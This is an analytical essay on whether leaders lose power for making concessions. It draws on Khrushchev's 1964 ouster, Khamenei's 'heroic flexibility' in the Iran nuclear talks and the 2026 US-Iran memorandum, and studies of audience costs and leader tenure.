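Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB and one of the plotters, met Khrushchev at the airport on 13 October. He had ordered military counter-intelligence to report even small troop movements to him. He replaced Khrushchev's bodyguards and cut Khrushchev off from the outside world. When an earlier group of colleagues tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957, he saved himself by bringing the Central Committee to Moscow, where his allies briefed the members as they arrived. This time the plotters brought the members in without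 telling him.

At the Presidium that afternoon, one colleague after another attacked Khrushchev and demanded that he resign. He resisted until late in the evening but gave up the next morning. He told them, "Write the statement about my departure," and said he would sign it.

The Central Committee met at six that evening. Suslov spoke for two hours about Khrushchev's "serious mistakes". According to Mlechin, he focused on agriculture, constant reorganisations, and haste and lack of seriousness in international affairs. Suslov added that Khrushchev accepted the criticism and had asked not to speak. No member asked to speak, and the committee dismissed Khrushchev unanimously.

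Time's *A Hard Day's Night*, which relied on Kremlin leaks, reports that Khrushchev harangued the Central Committee, members catcalled, and he lost by a narrow margin. Mlechin's quieter version is more believable, since the plotters had wanted a signed resignation so that they could avoid a debate. They didn't try to expel him from the committee that night, because that required a secret ballot and they could not be sure of a unanimous result.

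### What did they accuse him of?

Cuba did come up in the Presidium, if Khrushchev remembered correctly. His son Sergei reconstructed the session in *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall* from remarks his father made towards the end of his life. By this account, the main foreign-policy charges concerned the Cuban crisis, Suez and relations with China. Khrushchev replied that somebody's memory must be failing, since they had made all those decisions collectively, by majority vote. He also reproached his colleagues for having competed to say yes to him.

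The Presidium notes from October 1962 support the part of Khrushchev's answer about the retreat. But his reproach weakens that answer, because men competing to agree with him were hardly consenting independently.

Cuba is less evident in what the Central Committee heard. Mlechin does not mention Cuba in his summary of Suslov's speech, although the complaint about haste in international affairs could have covered it. The Evening Star's *Khrushchev Voted Out by Reds Secretly* (1964), an Associated Press report published three days later, lists a personality cult, nepotism, farm failures, damaged relations with other communist parties and cuts in the army, but not Cuba.

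A charge about Cuba appears at the end of October, in a forty-page dossier that the party was circulating among its members. Communist officials described the dossier to NZPA-Reuter, which listed the nineteen most important of its twenty-nine charges on 30 October. One was that Khrushchev had made errors over Cuba and in the Suez crisis of 1956. The others ranged from agriculture and economic planning to his preference for five-storey apartment blocks over taller buildings.

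The officials said that the dossier summarised speeches to the Central Committee by Suslov and by Dmitry Polyansky, a younger Presidium member. In Mlechin's account, only Suslov spoke there, and in Time's version Polyansky made his attack earlier, in the Presidium, over agriculture. The dossier may have drawn on a report Polyansky had prepared but never delivered to the committee. Either way, it is safer to treat "errors over Cuba" as a charge the party spread after the vote than as one that decided it.

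"Errors over Cuba" could mean sending the missiles or taking them out. NZPA-Reuter's only explanation is that agitators, who explained the party line at local meetings, had reportedly criticised Khrushchev for putting the missiles there. His successors had good reason to prefer that version. Several of them had called the withdrawal reasonable at the time, and condemning it would have implied that the Soviet Union should have risked a nuclear war. But the two complaints are hard to separate, because anyone who thought the missiles a foolish gamble could also blame him for the humiliation of having to remove them.

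### Why did they remove him?

The plotters had more immediate reasons than Cuba, many of which concerned their own jobs. Party rules that Khrushchev had pushed through in 1961 required each election to replace half the members of district committees, a third of regional committees and a quarter of the Central Committee. He had already abolished the party's rural district committees, and the farming plan he put forward in July 1964 left party bodies no role in running agriculture. By 17 September, when the Presidium held its last meeting before his holiday, his colleagues there had already agreed among themselves to get rid of him. At that meeting he complained again that there were too many old people at the top and told them to start choosing people for the next party congress.

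Khrushchev had also lost the support of most of the people who might have protected him. Thousands of officers had to leave the army after he cut it by 1.2 million men, and the state had no programme to find them work. He wanted to take away the KGB's military ranks. Higher prices and a currency reform had made him less popular with the public. He insulted colleagues to their faces, and his son Sergei recalls Brezhnev complaining that Khrushchev had once called him a loafer. Mlechin thinks Khrushchev fell because he had freed the country from fear and so no longer frightened anyone, although Mlechin also says Brezhnev was terrified of him to the end.

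Foreign policy mattered too, and China was probably the biggest part of it. According to the leaks in Time, the Presidium had voted Khrushchev down in February 1964 over an attack on Peking, and he had to wait a month before publishing it. The dossier accused him of turning a serious ideological dispute into a personal feud with Mao Zedong. Another charge touched on West Germany, and so on the unsettled question of Berlin, but it was about how he had made a decision. He had sent his son-in-law to West Germany without consulting the Presidium.

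After Khrushchev's removal, Brezhnev and Kosygin personally assured the American ambassador that they wanted friendly relations and made clear that they objected only to Khrushchev's methods and style, the Press's *Mr K. Threatened To Resign Earlier* (1964) reported. This suggests that they had not removed him for being too soft on Washington, but it is limited evidence, because new rulers would have had reason to reassure Washington whatever they thought of him. Their private discussions are better evidence. *After Khrushchev* (Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov, 2022) examined working notes of Presidium meetings from October 1964 to June 1965 and found that the new leaders reconsidered Soviet foreign policy and tried to repair relations with China and Albania, as one would expect if they thought he had mishandled the quarrel with Mao.

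Joseph Torigian doubts that policy explains Khrushchev's fall at all. Drawing on newly available archival sources, Torigian (2022) argues in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'* that the defeat was "far from preordained". Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures, the timing mattered, and the plotters themselves thought they were taking a serious risk. If Torigian is right, Khrushchev's failures, including Cuba, were not enough by themselves to bring him down. CIA director John McCone read the fall differently in a memorandum for the record written within days. He reasoned that such an abrupt removal pointed to "an issue of great depth" and that the new leaders would probably try to settle their differences with the Chinese, though he called this conjecture.

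The best argument that Cuba mattered is that plots take time. A Presidium member who was disgusted by the retreat in November 1962 could not safely have told anyone, and he might have waited two years for enough colleagues to share his view, so the delay does not rule Cuba out as a cause. But Mlechin dates the plotting to the months before October 1964, when Khrushchev was threatening his colleagues' posts, and no document from the removal puts Cuba among the main complaints against him. The retreat probably lowered his prestige somewhat and made him a little easier to attack, but the evidence falls well short of showing that he would have stayed in office without it.

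The case shows how a leader's colleagues can approve a concession and then use it against him long afterwards. Opposing the missile withdrawal in 1962 would have meant defying Khrushchev and might have meant war. Brezhnev and Suslov could instead agree to it, wait to see how it turned out, and count it among Khrushchev's personal errors once he was weak for other reasons. His defence was that they had all decided together, but he could make it only to the people who already knew this. The minutes were secret, and by Mlechin's account he never addressed the Central Committee that voted him out.

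## What did "heroic flexibility" do for Iran's leaders?

Khrushchev had to justify his retreat within days, whereas Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, offered his justification before his negotiators had signed anything. On 17 September 2013 he told commanders of the Revolutionary Guards, the armed force that protects the Islamic Republic and answers to him, that he was "not against proper political moves in diplomacy". He said he believed in what someone had called "heroic flexibility" many years earlier.

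The United States and five other powers were then pressing Iran to limit its enrichment of uranium, which can produce fuel for power stations or, at higher levels, material for bombs. Khamenei had the final say on foreign policy, so no agreement could hold without his support. The United States Institute of Peace's *Khamenei on Diplomacy* points out that he did not say whether "heroic flexibility" referred to the nuclear talks. But Hassan Rouhani, the new president, was about to attend the UN General Assembly in New York, and many people took the phrase as permission to deal with the West.

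Khamenei explained "heroic flexibility" by saying that a wrestler sometimes gives way for technical reasons but should not forget who his opponent is. In the same speech, he told the Guards that they should understand politics but did not need to act as guards there. The day before, Rouhani had warned them not to interfere. Because the commanders heard both a reason to accept diplomacy and an instruction to stay out of its way, it is hard to tell which one worked.

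### The imam who made peace

The older source of the phrase is a seventh-century peace treaty. Hasan ibn Ali was a grandson of the Prophet Muhammad and the second of the imams whom Shia Muslims regard as the Prophet's rightful successors. In 661 he gave up his claim to rule under a treaty with a stronger rival, Muawiya, the governor of Syria. His younger brother Husayn later refused to submit to Muawiya's son and died with a small band of followers at Karbala. Shias mourn Husayn every year on Ashura.

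Before the 1979 revolution, Khamenei translated into Persian a book by the scholar Razi al-Yasin on Hasan's treaty with Muawiya. Khamenei called the treaty "The Most Splendid Heroic Flexibility in History" in the Persian title, according to HaghighatNejad (2013) in *What Does Khamenei Mean by "Heroic Flexibility?"*. Most Iranians belong to a branch of Shiism that holds the imams, including Hasan, to be free from error, so a pious hardliner can't easily call Hasan's peace cowardly. Hasan made peace without ever coming to support Muawiya, and in Khamenei's telling he endured a hardship that nobody could bear without God's help and came out of it proud and victorious. A Guards commander could see a deal with Washington the same way and accept it without changing his opinion of the United States.

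The parallel was also awkward because of how Hasan's peace came about and how it ended. He made peace because he was losing, and Shia tradition holds that Muawiya then broke the terms. Khamenei himself had rejected the comparison in May 2000, when Iran was under much less pressure. He said that no power could impose a peace like Hasan's on the Islamic world, and that if the enemy pressed too hard, "an incident like Karbala will occur". In 2013 he drew on the heroic part of the story but left out the defeat, and HaghighatNejad notes that he still described Iran as advancing towards victory.

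### Permission to talk

Khamenei had already permitted more than the speech suggested. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in 2012 and again in early 2013, while the hardliner Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was still president. At the second meeting the Americans, who had previously wanted no enrichment on Iranian soil, indicated that they might accept some under strict limits and inspection.

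Khamenei's public language also softened. In 2010, according to USIP's *Timeline*, he said Iran was ready to negotiate, "but not with America", and compared the Americans to a thug who twists a shopkeeper's arm until he sells a 100-toman jar of honey for 30. On 21 March 2013 he said he was not optimistic about talks with the Americans but was not opposed to them. Rouhani won the presidency that June after promising to get sanctions eased.

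Rouhani needed protection from hardliners, partly because of things Khamenei had said. As chief nuclear negotiator in 2003, Rouhani had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend the most worrying parts of the programme. Khamenei approved the deal with apparent reluctance and abandoned it two years later, according to Brookings' *As Nuclear Talks Resume, Iran’s Supreme Skeptic Dismisses Prospects for Diplomacy*. He then spent years calling it a "retreat", and conservatives quoted him to accuse Rouhani of giving in to the West. HaghighatNejad read the September speech as an attempt to prevent a repeat of this, at least for a time. He warned that Khamenei might later side with the opponents of compromise, as he had before.

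The phrase was vague enough for both camps to use. Reformist newspapers read it as permission to compromise, while hardline papers read it as a change in tactics but not in Iran's goals.

Khamenei sided with the hardliners in that argument on 20 November, days before Iran signed an interim agreement in Geneva. He was speaking to 50,000 members of the Basij, the Guards' volunteer militia. In the excerpts in Brookings' *As Nuclear Talks Inch Forward, Iran’s Supreme Leader Tacks Right*, he complained that some people had taken heroic flexibility to mean giving up the system's ideals. He said it meant "artistic maneuver to achieve the goal", and that a move could go backwards as well as forwards, as on a battlefield. He said Iran would not yield "even one iota" of its nuclear rights. He also insisted that everyone support the officials doing the work, and said he did not get involved in the details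 of the negotiations.

Iran specialists disagreed about why Khamenei gave such a speech at that moment. He might have been shielding himself from criticism over a deal that looked soft, or encouraging the right to wreck it. Brookings warns against reading too much into the speech, because he had said all of it before. But by February 2014 he had denounced the United States before each round of talks since the autumn, and Brookings took this as a sign that he cared more about the outcome than he admitted. A leader who expected nothing from the talks would have had less reason to state his objections beforehand.

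Khamenei usually combined support and doubt in a single speech. On 3 November 2013 he said that nobody should see the negotiators as compromisers, since they were "children of the revolution", but he also said he was not optimistic about the talks. In February 2014 he promised that Iran would not go back on what it had started, while insisting that the talks would lead nowhere. He could therefore point to his permission if the talks succeeded and to his warnings if they failed.

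### How Iran ratified the 2015 deal

Khamenei also set public limits on the negotiations. In April 2014 he said that Iran would not give up any of its nuclear achievements or stop its research. That autumn his office released infographics setting out red lines for the negotiators. On 23 June 2015, three weeks before the final agreement, he announced seven more on national television. Some contradicted the White House's account of the framework the two sides had announced that April. For example, he rejected restrictions of ten years or more on research and development.

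Red lines like these can strengthen a negotiator's hand, but should also raise the audience cost of giving way. Yet the agreement of 14 July 2015 limited Iran's enrichment capacity for ten years and the level of enrichment for fifteen, and Khamenei suffered no visible consequences. He had softened the commitment in advance by refusing to take a position on the deal, saying in April that he neither agreed with it nor opposed it, because nothing binding had happened yet. He also restrained its opponents. In late May, after a heated exchange between a lawmaker and the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, he appeared to rein in parliament.

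Rouhani's government did not want a parliamentary vote on the agreement, arguing that a vote would turn voluntary commitments into legal duties. Khamenei said in September that parliament should not be sidelined. In Hyde and Saunders's terms, he raised the level of domestic constraint when he could have left it alone. On 11 October parliament approved the outline of a bill on implementing the deal by 139 votes to 100, with 12 abstentions. Two days later it passed the full bill by 161 to 59, with 13 abstentions. The Guardian Council, the body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, approved it the next day.

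The number of opponents fell by 41 in two days, although lawmakers had been able to read the agreement since July. Bargaining among lawmakers may explain some of the change, and word from senior leaders may explain more. A substantial minority still opposed the deal in public, even though the leader had let it reach a vote.

Khamenei himself approved the deal in a letter to Rouhani on 21 October, but he attached conditions. These included that any new sanctions, on any pretext, would count as a breach, and that Iran should not ship out its enriched uranium or rebuild its Arak reactor until international inspectors had closed their file on its past weapons work. By then the Supreme National Security Council, which brings together the heads of the government and the armed forces, had also approved the deal, so Khamenei consented only after every institution that might later share the blame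 had done so.

Khamenei needed that protection in 2018, when the United States left the agreement. According to *Iran's Supreme Leader Putting 'Heroic Flexibility' Aside* (Carmi, 2019), he repeatedly attacked Rouhani and Zarif for letting the Americans fool them, and argued that Iran should never have negotiated with the Obama administration, although he had personally allowed those negotiations.

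### Did the phrase move anyone?

Khamenei's authority probably helped Iran's leaders more than the phrase "heroic flexibility" did. He allowed the Oman talks before he gave the speech, so he was using the phrase to explain a decision he had largely made already. The phrase also didn't convert the most committed hardliners, who were still attacking Zarif in 2015 and voted against the deal that October.

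An episode in 2019 comes close to testing whether the language of heroic flexibility works without Khamenei's authority. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, nearly brokered a compromise between Rouhani and President Trump, in which the United States would reportedly have lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2017. Rouhani said the plan followed Iran's principles and he was ready for "any kind of self-sacrifice" to preserve the nation's rights. Carmi calls this Rouhani's version of heroic flexibility. A few hours later Khamenei told the Guards that the Europeans' attempts to arrange a meeting were part of an American plot to create a "symbolic image of an Iranian surrender". The plan had already failed by then, despite Rouhani's offer of self-sacrifice, and it is unclear whether Khamenei had ordered its rejection.

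The phrase may still have made it easier for officers to obey. An officer who had denounced talks for years had to explain the change to his men, and citing an imam's example was more dignified than citing an order. This is hard to check, because an officer who repeated the phrase would probably have obeyed without it.

Sanctions partly explain why Khamenei changed course when he did, which neither the phrase nor his authority can explain. By 2013 they had cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, and he had dismissed a peace like Hasan's when the pressure was much lighter. But he kept refusing as the sanctions tightened, and in February 2013 he said that negotiation and pressure were incompatible. Rouhani's election gave him a team that foreign governments would take seriously and a president who could take the blame. The election can't have started the process, since the Oman talks came first,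 and Brookings suggests that Khamenei may even have helped arrange Rouhani's rise.

The American shift on enrichment may have mattered most. A ban would have contradicted almost everything Khamenei had said about Iran's nuclear rights, whereas limits let him claim that Iran had kept the right to enrich and accepted only restrictions. In Putnam's terms, the United States moved towards Iran's win-set, and "heroic flexibility" then helped Khamenei present the result.

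Khamenei's career is also evidence against the claim that domestic audiences are the main obstacle to concessions. He was very secure in office. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that can formally dismiss a supreme leader, has never dismissed one. Yet he refused direct talks for years, abandoned the 2003 bargain, and in 2009 blocked a deal Ahmadinejad had negotiated to send most of Iran's low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. Brookings describes him as "profoundly convinced" of American immorality and greed, and he feared that normal relations would make Iran lose its revolutionary character. These beliefs seem to explain his refusals better than fear of the Guards does. He did depend on the Guards' loyalty, though, and his care to avoid blame suggests that he took their opinion seriously.

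### The memorandum of June 2026

The Imam Hasan parallel returned to Iranian debate in 2025, when Tehran was again negotiating with Washington over enrichment. Israel attacked Iran that June, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes started a second, larger war and killed Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba, wounded in the attack, succeeded him in March. Mojtaba had still not appeared in public when Iran and the United States reached an agreement in June.

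According to NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), President Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the memorandum on 17 June, along with the prime minister of Pakistan, which had mediated. It declared the war over. Iran was to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the passage through which Gulf oil reaches the sea, and the United States was to lift its naval blockade. Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) also lists sixty days of nuclear negotiations, permission for Iran to sell oil during that time, and large economic incentives if Iran signed a final deal.

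Iran promised not to obtain or develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its stock of enriched uranium on site under international supervision. The two sides left enrichment itself for later. In return, the United States committed to "terminate all types of sanctions", according to Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.

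Outsiders could see more of how the memorandum was ratified than most autocracies allow. Pezeshkian revealed that the Supreme National Security Council voted 12 to 1 for the diplomatic track, according to ANI's *Iran's Pezeshkian Defends US Talks with Khamenei Backing* (2026). One of his aides had already said that all but one member, whom he did not name, agreed to the memorandum. The Egyptian news site Veto (2026), which reported the aide's remarks, noted that the council's decisions take effect only once the supreme leader approves them.

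Mojtaba Khamenei announced his approval on 18 June, in a message read on state television. The New Indian Express' *Iran's supreme leader says Trump 'used all kinds of levers'* (2026) quotes him in translation as saying, "In principle, I had a different view". He did not explain that view. He said he had given permission because Pezeshkian promised, on behalf of the whole council, to protect the rights of the nation and the "Resistance Front", Iran's network of allied armed groups. He added that Trump had pushed for the deal "out of desperation", and that meeting the Americans face to face would not mean accepting their point of view.

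Mojtaba Khamenei went further than his father in assigning responsibility. His message recorded Pezeshkian's "explicit acceptance of responsibility", according to Ya Libnan's *Iran’s supreme leader says Trump signed the deal out of desperation* (2026), which reprints a report by Axios. The Israeli analyst Raz Zimmt told Axios that Khamenei could claim credit if the talks produced a favourable agreement, and that if they failed his supporters could say he had never truly backed them. Ali Khamenei had also left himself able to disown his negotiators' talks, but he had given them a doctrine they could cite. Mojtaba gave his negotiators permission but said he disagreed, and he offered no religious precedent. They still got the memorandum signed, which is further evidence that the leader's consent matters more than how he presents it.

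### Protests by the government's own supporters

Opponents of the deal were already protesting in the streets. In a central Tehran square, they chanted "Araghchi, be ashamed" at Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, and denounced Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of parliament and chief negotiator, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian hardliners protest against Ghalibaf, Araghchi over US deal*. There were also protests in Mashhad, where critics accused the negotiators of weakening Iran's hold on the strait, according to Gulf News' *Iran protests target top diplomat over US deal talks*. Protesters also asked the two men, "what about my leader's blood?", a slogan from which Radio Farda (2026), the Persian service of an American-funded broadcaster, took its headline.

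That slogan shows why the Hasan precedent would have been harder to use in 2026. Iranians were then being asked to make terms with an enemy that had killed their leader, a situation much closer to the story of Husayn than in 2013, when they were being asked to bend to an enemy that had imposed sanctions.

The protesters came from the government's own base. Pourostad's *Iran's Hard-Line Preachers Split Over Deal With Washington* reports that the dispute reached the religious establishments and street gatherings that have long been the Islamic Republic's most loyal supporters. One lawmaker disclosed what he said were Khamenei's classified letters about the talks, which led to legal action, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian MP leaks Khamenei letters on US deal, sparks legal action*. RFE/RL's *Is The Deal With Washington Fracturing Iran's Elite Consensus?* cites a rogue statement by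 senior clerics and the censorship of a prime-time broadcast as signs of deep divisions.

Araghchi and Ghalibaf seemed to take the danger seriously. They avoided being photographed with JD Vance, the American vice president and head of the US delegation. Public praise from the commander of the Quds Force, the branch of the Guards that operates abroad, also protected them, because hardliners could hardly dismiss him as a dove. Some analysts judged in June that the hardliners lacked the power to block a deal. They were right about the memorandum, which Iran signed despite the protests and the leader's own doubts.

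### Why the talks have stalled

No final deal followed. By November Vance was seeking a new ceasefire, according to Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire*, and the United States was again blockading Iran. Vance wrote to Mohsen Rezaei, head of the Supreme National Security Council, to propose direct talks. Rezaei called the proposal a sign of Iran's "strength and victory", and Araghchi said on 31 October that he saw no need to meet the Americans at this stage. Warnings against submission continued in Tehran in November. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal, because "we've got their money" and "we've got their Strait!", and told Vance to focus on crime and corruption in American cities. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes these exchanges.

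Contacts have continued through mediators. On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials at the White House to make sure both were giving Tehran the same message. The United States and Iran have no direct talks planned, and Trump has said he will not decide on his next steps before the new year, according to Ravid (2026), in *Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials to coordinate Iran outreach*. Araghchi said on 6 December that Iran would never leave the negotiating table, despite American attacks during earlier rounds, the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported.

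One explanation for the stalemate is that Iranian hardliners have gained influence since June. Rezaei, a close confidant of Mojtaba Khamenei, has taken a larger role, and American officials are unsure whether Ghalibaf still leads the negotiations. The mediators need separate channels, with Qatar talking mostly to Ghalibaf, Araghchi and Rezaei, and the Emirates to Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Guards. American officials complain that Iran has shown no willingness to make significant compromises, and Iran still bars international inspectors from the bombed nuclear sites. In a 13 November report, the inspectors noted regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where they believe Iran stores enriched uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible.

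The other explanation is what the United States has done and what it is offering. Iran wants it to lift sanctions and end the blockade before the two sides meet, and Washington refuses to make concessions just to get a meeting. Israel and the United States have attacked Iran twice since 2025 while diplomacy was under way, and the United States left the 2015 deal that an earlier president had agreed to. Even an Iranian leader with no hardliners to worry about could conclude that meeting Vance under a blockade would gain him little and might not prevent another attack. Trump's statement that he needs no deal gives Tehran less reason to take risks for one.

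The June vote is the best evidence against blaming the hardliners alone. Twelve of the council's thirteen members supported the talks even though hardliners were already protesting. The balance inside the leadership may have shifted since, and Mojtaba Khamenei's "different view" may always have been the real limit. But the Iranian demands that now prevent a meeting are for an end to sanctions and the blockade, which a moderate such as Pezeshkian would also have good reason to want.

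A Qatari draft could help separate the two explanations. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), citing an Associated Press report, the United States would end the blockade and release some frozen Iranian assets, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under its arrangement with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. If the United States accepted and Iran still refused, the hardliners would look like the main obstacle. So far Iran is studying the draft, the White House has not responded, and the Americans object to the arrangement with Oman.

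The Trump administration has also turned down talks between American officials and officers of the Revolutionary Guards, who are the most likely to block a deal. According to Ravid, the Emirates have proposed such talks several times since August.

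## Do leaders who concede lose power, and is that why they refuse?

Nikita Khrushchev lost power two years after he conceded over Cuba, while Ali Khamenei stayed in power for more than ten years after he conceded in 2015, until an air strike killed him. Two cases can't show whether conceding is generally dangerous for leaders, so political scientists have studied data on hundreds of them. Most of the data covers lost wars and abandoned threats, which are easier to count than demands that leaders quietly accepted.

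### The leader's choice

A simple model helps in reading the results. Suppose a concession would bring the leader a benefit B, such as an end to sanctions. If he concedes, he loses office with probability c. If he refuses, he loses it with probability r. Staying in office is worth V to him. On average, conceding gives him B + (1 − c)V and refusing gives him (1 − r)V, so he does better to concede if

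B > (c − r)V

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | B | c | r | V | (c − r)V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 100 | 15 | Refuses |
| A justification makes conceding safer | 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | Concedes |
| Refusing becomes riskier | 10 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100 | 5 | Concedes |
| Losing office would hurt less | 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 40 | 6 | Concedes |
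| Conceding is safer, but he expects further demands | 2 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 100 | 5 | Refuses |

This is a simplification, since real leaders can only guess at these probabilities, and some refuse because they think a concession is wrong. But it shows why we can learn little from the risk of conceding until we also know the risk of refusing. If a leader has a 40 percent chance of losing office if he concedes and a 38 percent chance if he refuses, domestic politics gives him almost no reason to hold out. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's junta in 1982, refused to withdraw from the Falklands and lost office within days of his army's surrender there.

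### What a public vow adds

Audience costs, the extra penalty for going back on a public commitment, are one part of c. In the table, a televised vow might raise c from 0.15 to 0.25, cancelling the justification's entire effect.

In Fearon's theory, a leader may want to face punishment at home for conceding, because the risk shows the other side that he is serious. It may also give him a reason to fight that he did not have before. If the other side sees this in time, it gives way. If both leaders commit themselves before either learns how determined the other is, they can end up in a war over something neither would have fought for at the start.

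Researchers can measure the punishment by comparing a leader who backs down either with one who never entered the dispute or with one who refuses to settle and fights. They have often conflated the two comparisons, but only the second corresponds to c − r. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager 2011) makes the second comparison for American presidents and concludes that audience costs can grow so large that a president would sometimes rather fight a war he will not win than back down.

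### Which autocrats have to worry?

Fearon expected democratic leaders to be the most exposed, because voters can remove them. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that this view underestimates how many dictators depend on colleagues who could throw them out. Those colleagues are more willing to remove a leader if they expect to keep their own posts afterwards. When Khrushchev fell, nearly all the other top Soviet officials kept their posts. Haile Selassie of Ethiopia, by contrast, chose many ministers from obscure families, so they stood to lose everything if he lost power.

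Weeks expected leaders of single-party governments and military juntas to be more constrained than personal rulers, who control the secret police and senior appointments themselves. She grouped ruling families, such as Saudi Arabia's, with the parties and juntas because relatives can work together to replace a king.

Weeks tested this indirectly, through the responses of foreign governments to threats. If a leader would suffer at home for backing down, foreign governments should take his threats more seriously and be less likely to resist with military action of their own. Across 1,582 military disputes from 1946 to 1999, targets were less likely to resist democracies than all other governments taken together. When she separated autocracies by type, the difference disappeared for most of them. With other conditions held at typical values, she estimated that a target had about a 27 percent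 chance of resisting a threat from a stable democracy or a single-party state, compared with 37 percent for a military regime and 48 percent for a personal ruler. The estimate for military regimes was too uncertain to distinguish from the one for democracies.

This evidence concerns leaders who make threats, whereas the leaders in most of the cases so far received them. It suggests that foreign governments see party elites and juntas as able to punish a leader. It can't show what either group would punish him for, and the two may want different things. In later work on how wars start, Weeks called a government run by a civilian party elite a "machine". According to *Checks and Balances*, a teaching text that explains this work, she expected machines to be no more warlike than democracies, but juntas to be more warlike because officers learn to see force as a normal option and to distrust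 diplomacy. By the same reasoning, a general who answers to other generals should find a military concession harder to defend than a party secretary would.

Weeks found in 2012 that personal rulers were more belligerent than democracies, while civilian party regimes were not. This is a problem for the claim that domestic audiences are the main obstacle to concessions. Personal rulers are the hardest leaders to remove, so if the claim were right, they should be the most accommodating. The evidence is indirect, because starting fights is different from refusing demands.

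### What happened to leaders who gave way?

The study closest to the question, *When Doves Cry* (Colaresi 2004), looks at rivals, which are pairs of states with a long record of hostility. It uses data from 1950 to 1990 to estimate how events during a leader's time in office change his risk of losing it. It finds strong evidence that leaders who offered a rival cooperation and got none back were more likely to lose power than leaders who took a harder line.

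The finding is about concessions that bring nothing in return, so it doesn't show that a leader who trades one concession for another runs the same risk. If anything, it gives a state that demands a concession a reason to reciprocate promptly and visibly, since a leader who concedes first and then waits may lose office before getting anything back. Colaresi also describes the penalty as an electoral one, and most rivalries include at least one leader who faces no meaningful election.

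Other researchers have studied defeat in war, which usually forces a leader to concede something. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders* (2004), Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans used data on leaders since 1919 and found that the outcome of a war made little difference to how long democratic leaders lasted, while autocrats who lost were in more danger of losing office. This is surprising if elections are the main way of punishing failure.

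Alexandre Debs and Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that a leader will concede more to avoid a war if the outcome barely affects his hold on office and if losing office is not too painful. Losing office is often worse for a dictator, who may be imprisoned or shot, than for a prime minister, who can return to private life. In the model above, this makes V much larger for the dictator. If V is 1,000 and conceding adds only 2 percentage points to his risk of losing office, he still needs a benefit above 20 to concede.

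Goemans had used similar reasoning in *War and Punishment* (2000) to explain why Germany's rulers fought on in the First World War. They feared that even a modest defeat would bring revolution and severe personal punishment. A total defeat could hardly be worse for them, so they gambled on winning. The overall chance of losing office does not explain that choice.

In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost a war but spared other leaders who lost. She calls a leader culpable if he was in charge when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to someone who was. By that definition, Mojtaba Khamenei inherited responsibility for the 2026 war from his father. Culpable leaders were also more likely to get a favourable result, as one would expect if they had more reason to keep fighting.

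In *Understanding Leader Behavior*, a set of slides on her research, Croco describes a dataset of 396 leaders in 291 warring states, covering 85 wars. She also describes a joint study of every leader at war since 1945, *War outcomes and leader tenure*, which considers both whether leaders were to blame and how vulnerable they were to removal. Losing a war affected how long culpable democratic leaders stayed in office, as well as culpable autocrats whom others could remove. It did not affect the tenure of less vulnerable autocrats.

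This helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether democrats or dictators suffer more. Some democratic leaders had inherited their wars, and some dictators were nearly impossible to remove, so the average for either group combined leaders in real danger with leaders in little danger. It also suggests that a new leader from a different faction can concede most safely, because he can blame the policy he is abandoning on the person who started it. If Croco is right, a change of leader can make a deal possible even if the country's interests and the terms on offer stay the same.

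### The missing cases

Leaders who expect to be punished for conceding tend not to concede, so all these studies face the selection problem that Schultz raised about threats.

Suppose 200 leaders face the demand in the table's first row, where B is 10, V is 100 and r is 0.10. Conceding would carry a 15 percent risk of losing office for half of them and a 40 percent risk for the other half. The first hundred concede, and 15 lose office. The second hundred refuse, and 10 lose office. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that conceding adds 5 percentage points to the risk. But it would have added 30 points for the leaders who refused, which is why they refused. The average increase in risk from conceding, across all 200 leaders, is 17.5 points.

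The bias could also run the other way and make conceding look more dangerous than it is. A president whose economy is collapsing may accept a foreign demand to get sanctions lifted, then lose office because of the economy. The data would show a concession followed by his fall, though the concession may have delayed it. States may also choose to make demands of leaders who already look weak.

Researchers have tried to get round the missing cases by inferring audience costs from how governments behave. Weeks did this by studying how targets respond to threats. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) builds a mathematical model of repeated crises and estimates how large audience costs would have to be for governments to act as they did. It uses crises that leaders avoided as well as those they entered. But the estimates depend on the model, and a government that stayed out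 of a dispute because it didn't care would look much like one that stayed out because it feared its public.

### What the critics deny

In *Audience Costs*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg (2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises in which audience-cost theory should have worked well, and found little sign that fear of punishment for a broken threat was important in any of them. Snyder and Borghard looked for the most telling kind of case, in which a public opposed military action but still punished its leader for not carrying out a threat to take it. They found no clear example. Where audience costs did play some part, the public had been hawkish before the leader made any threat.

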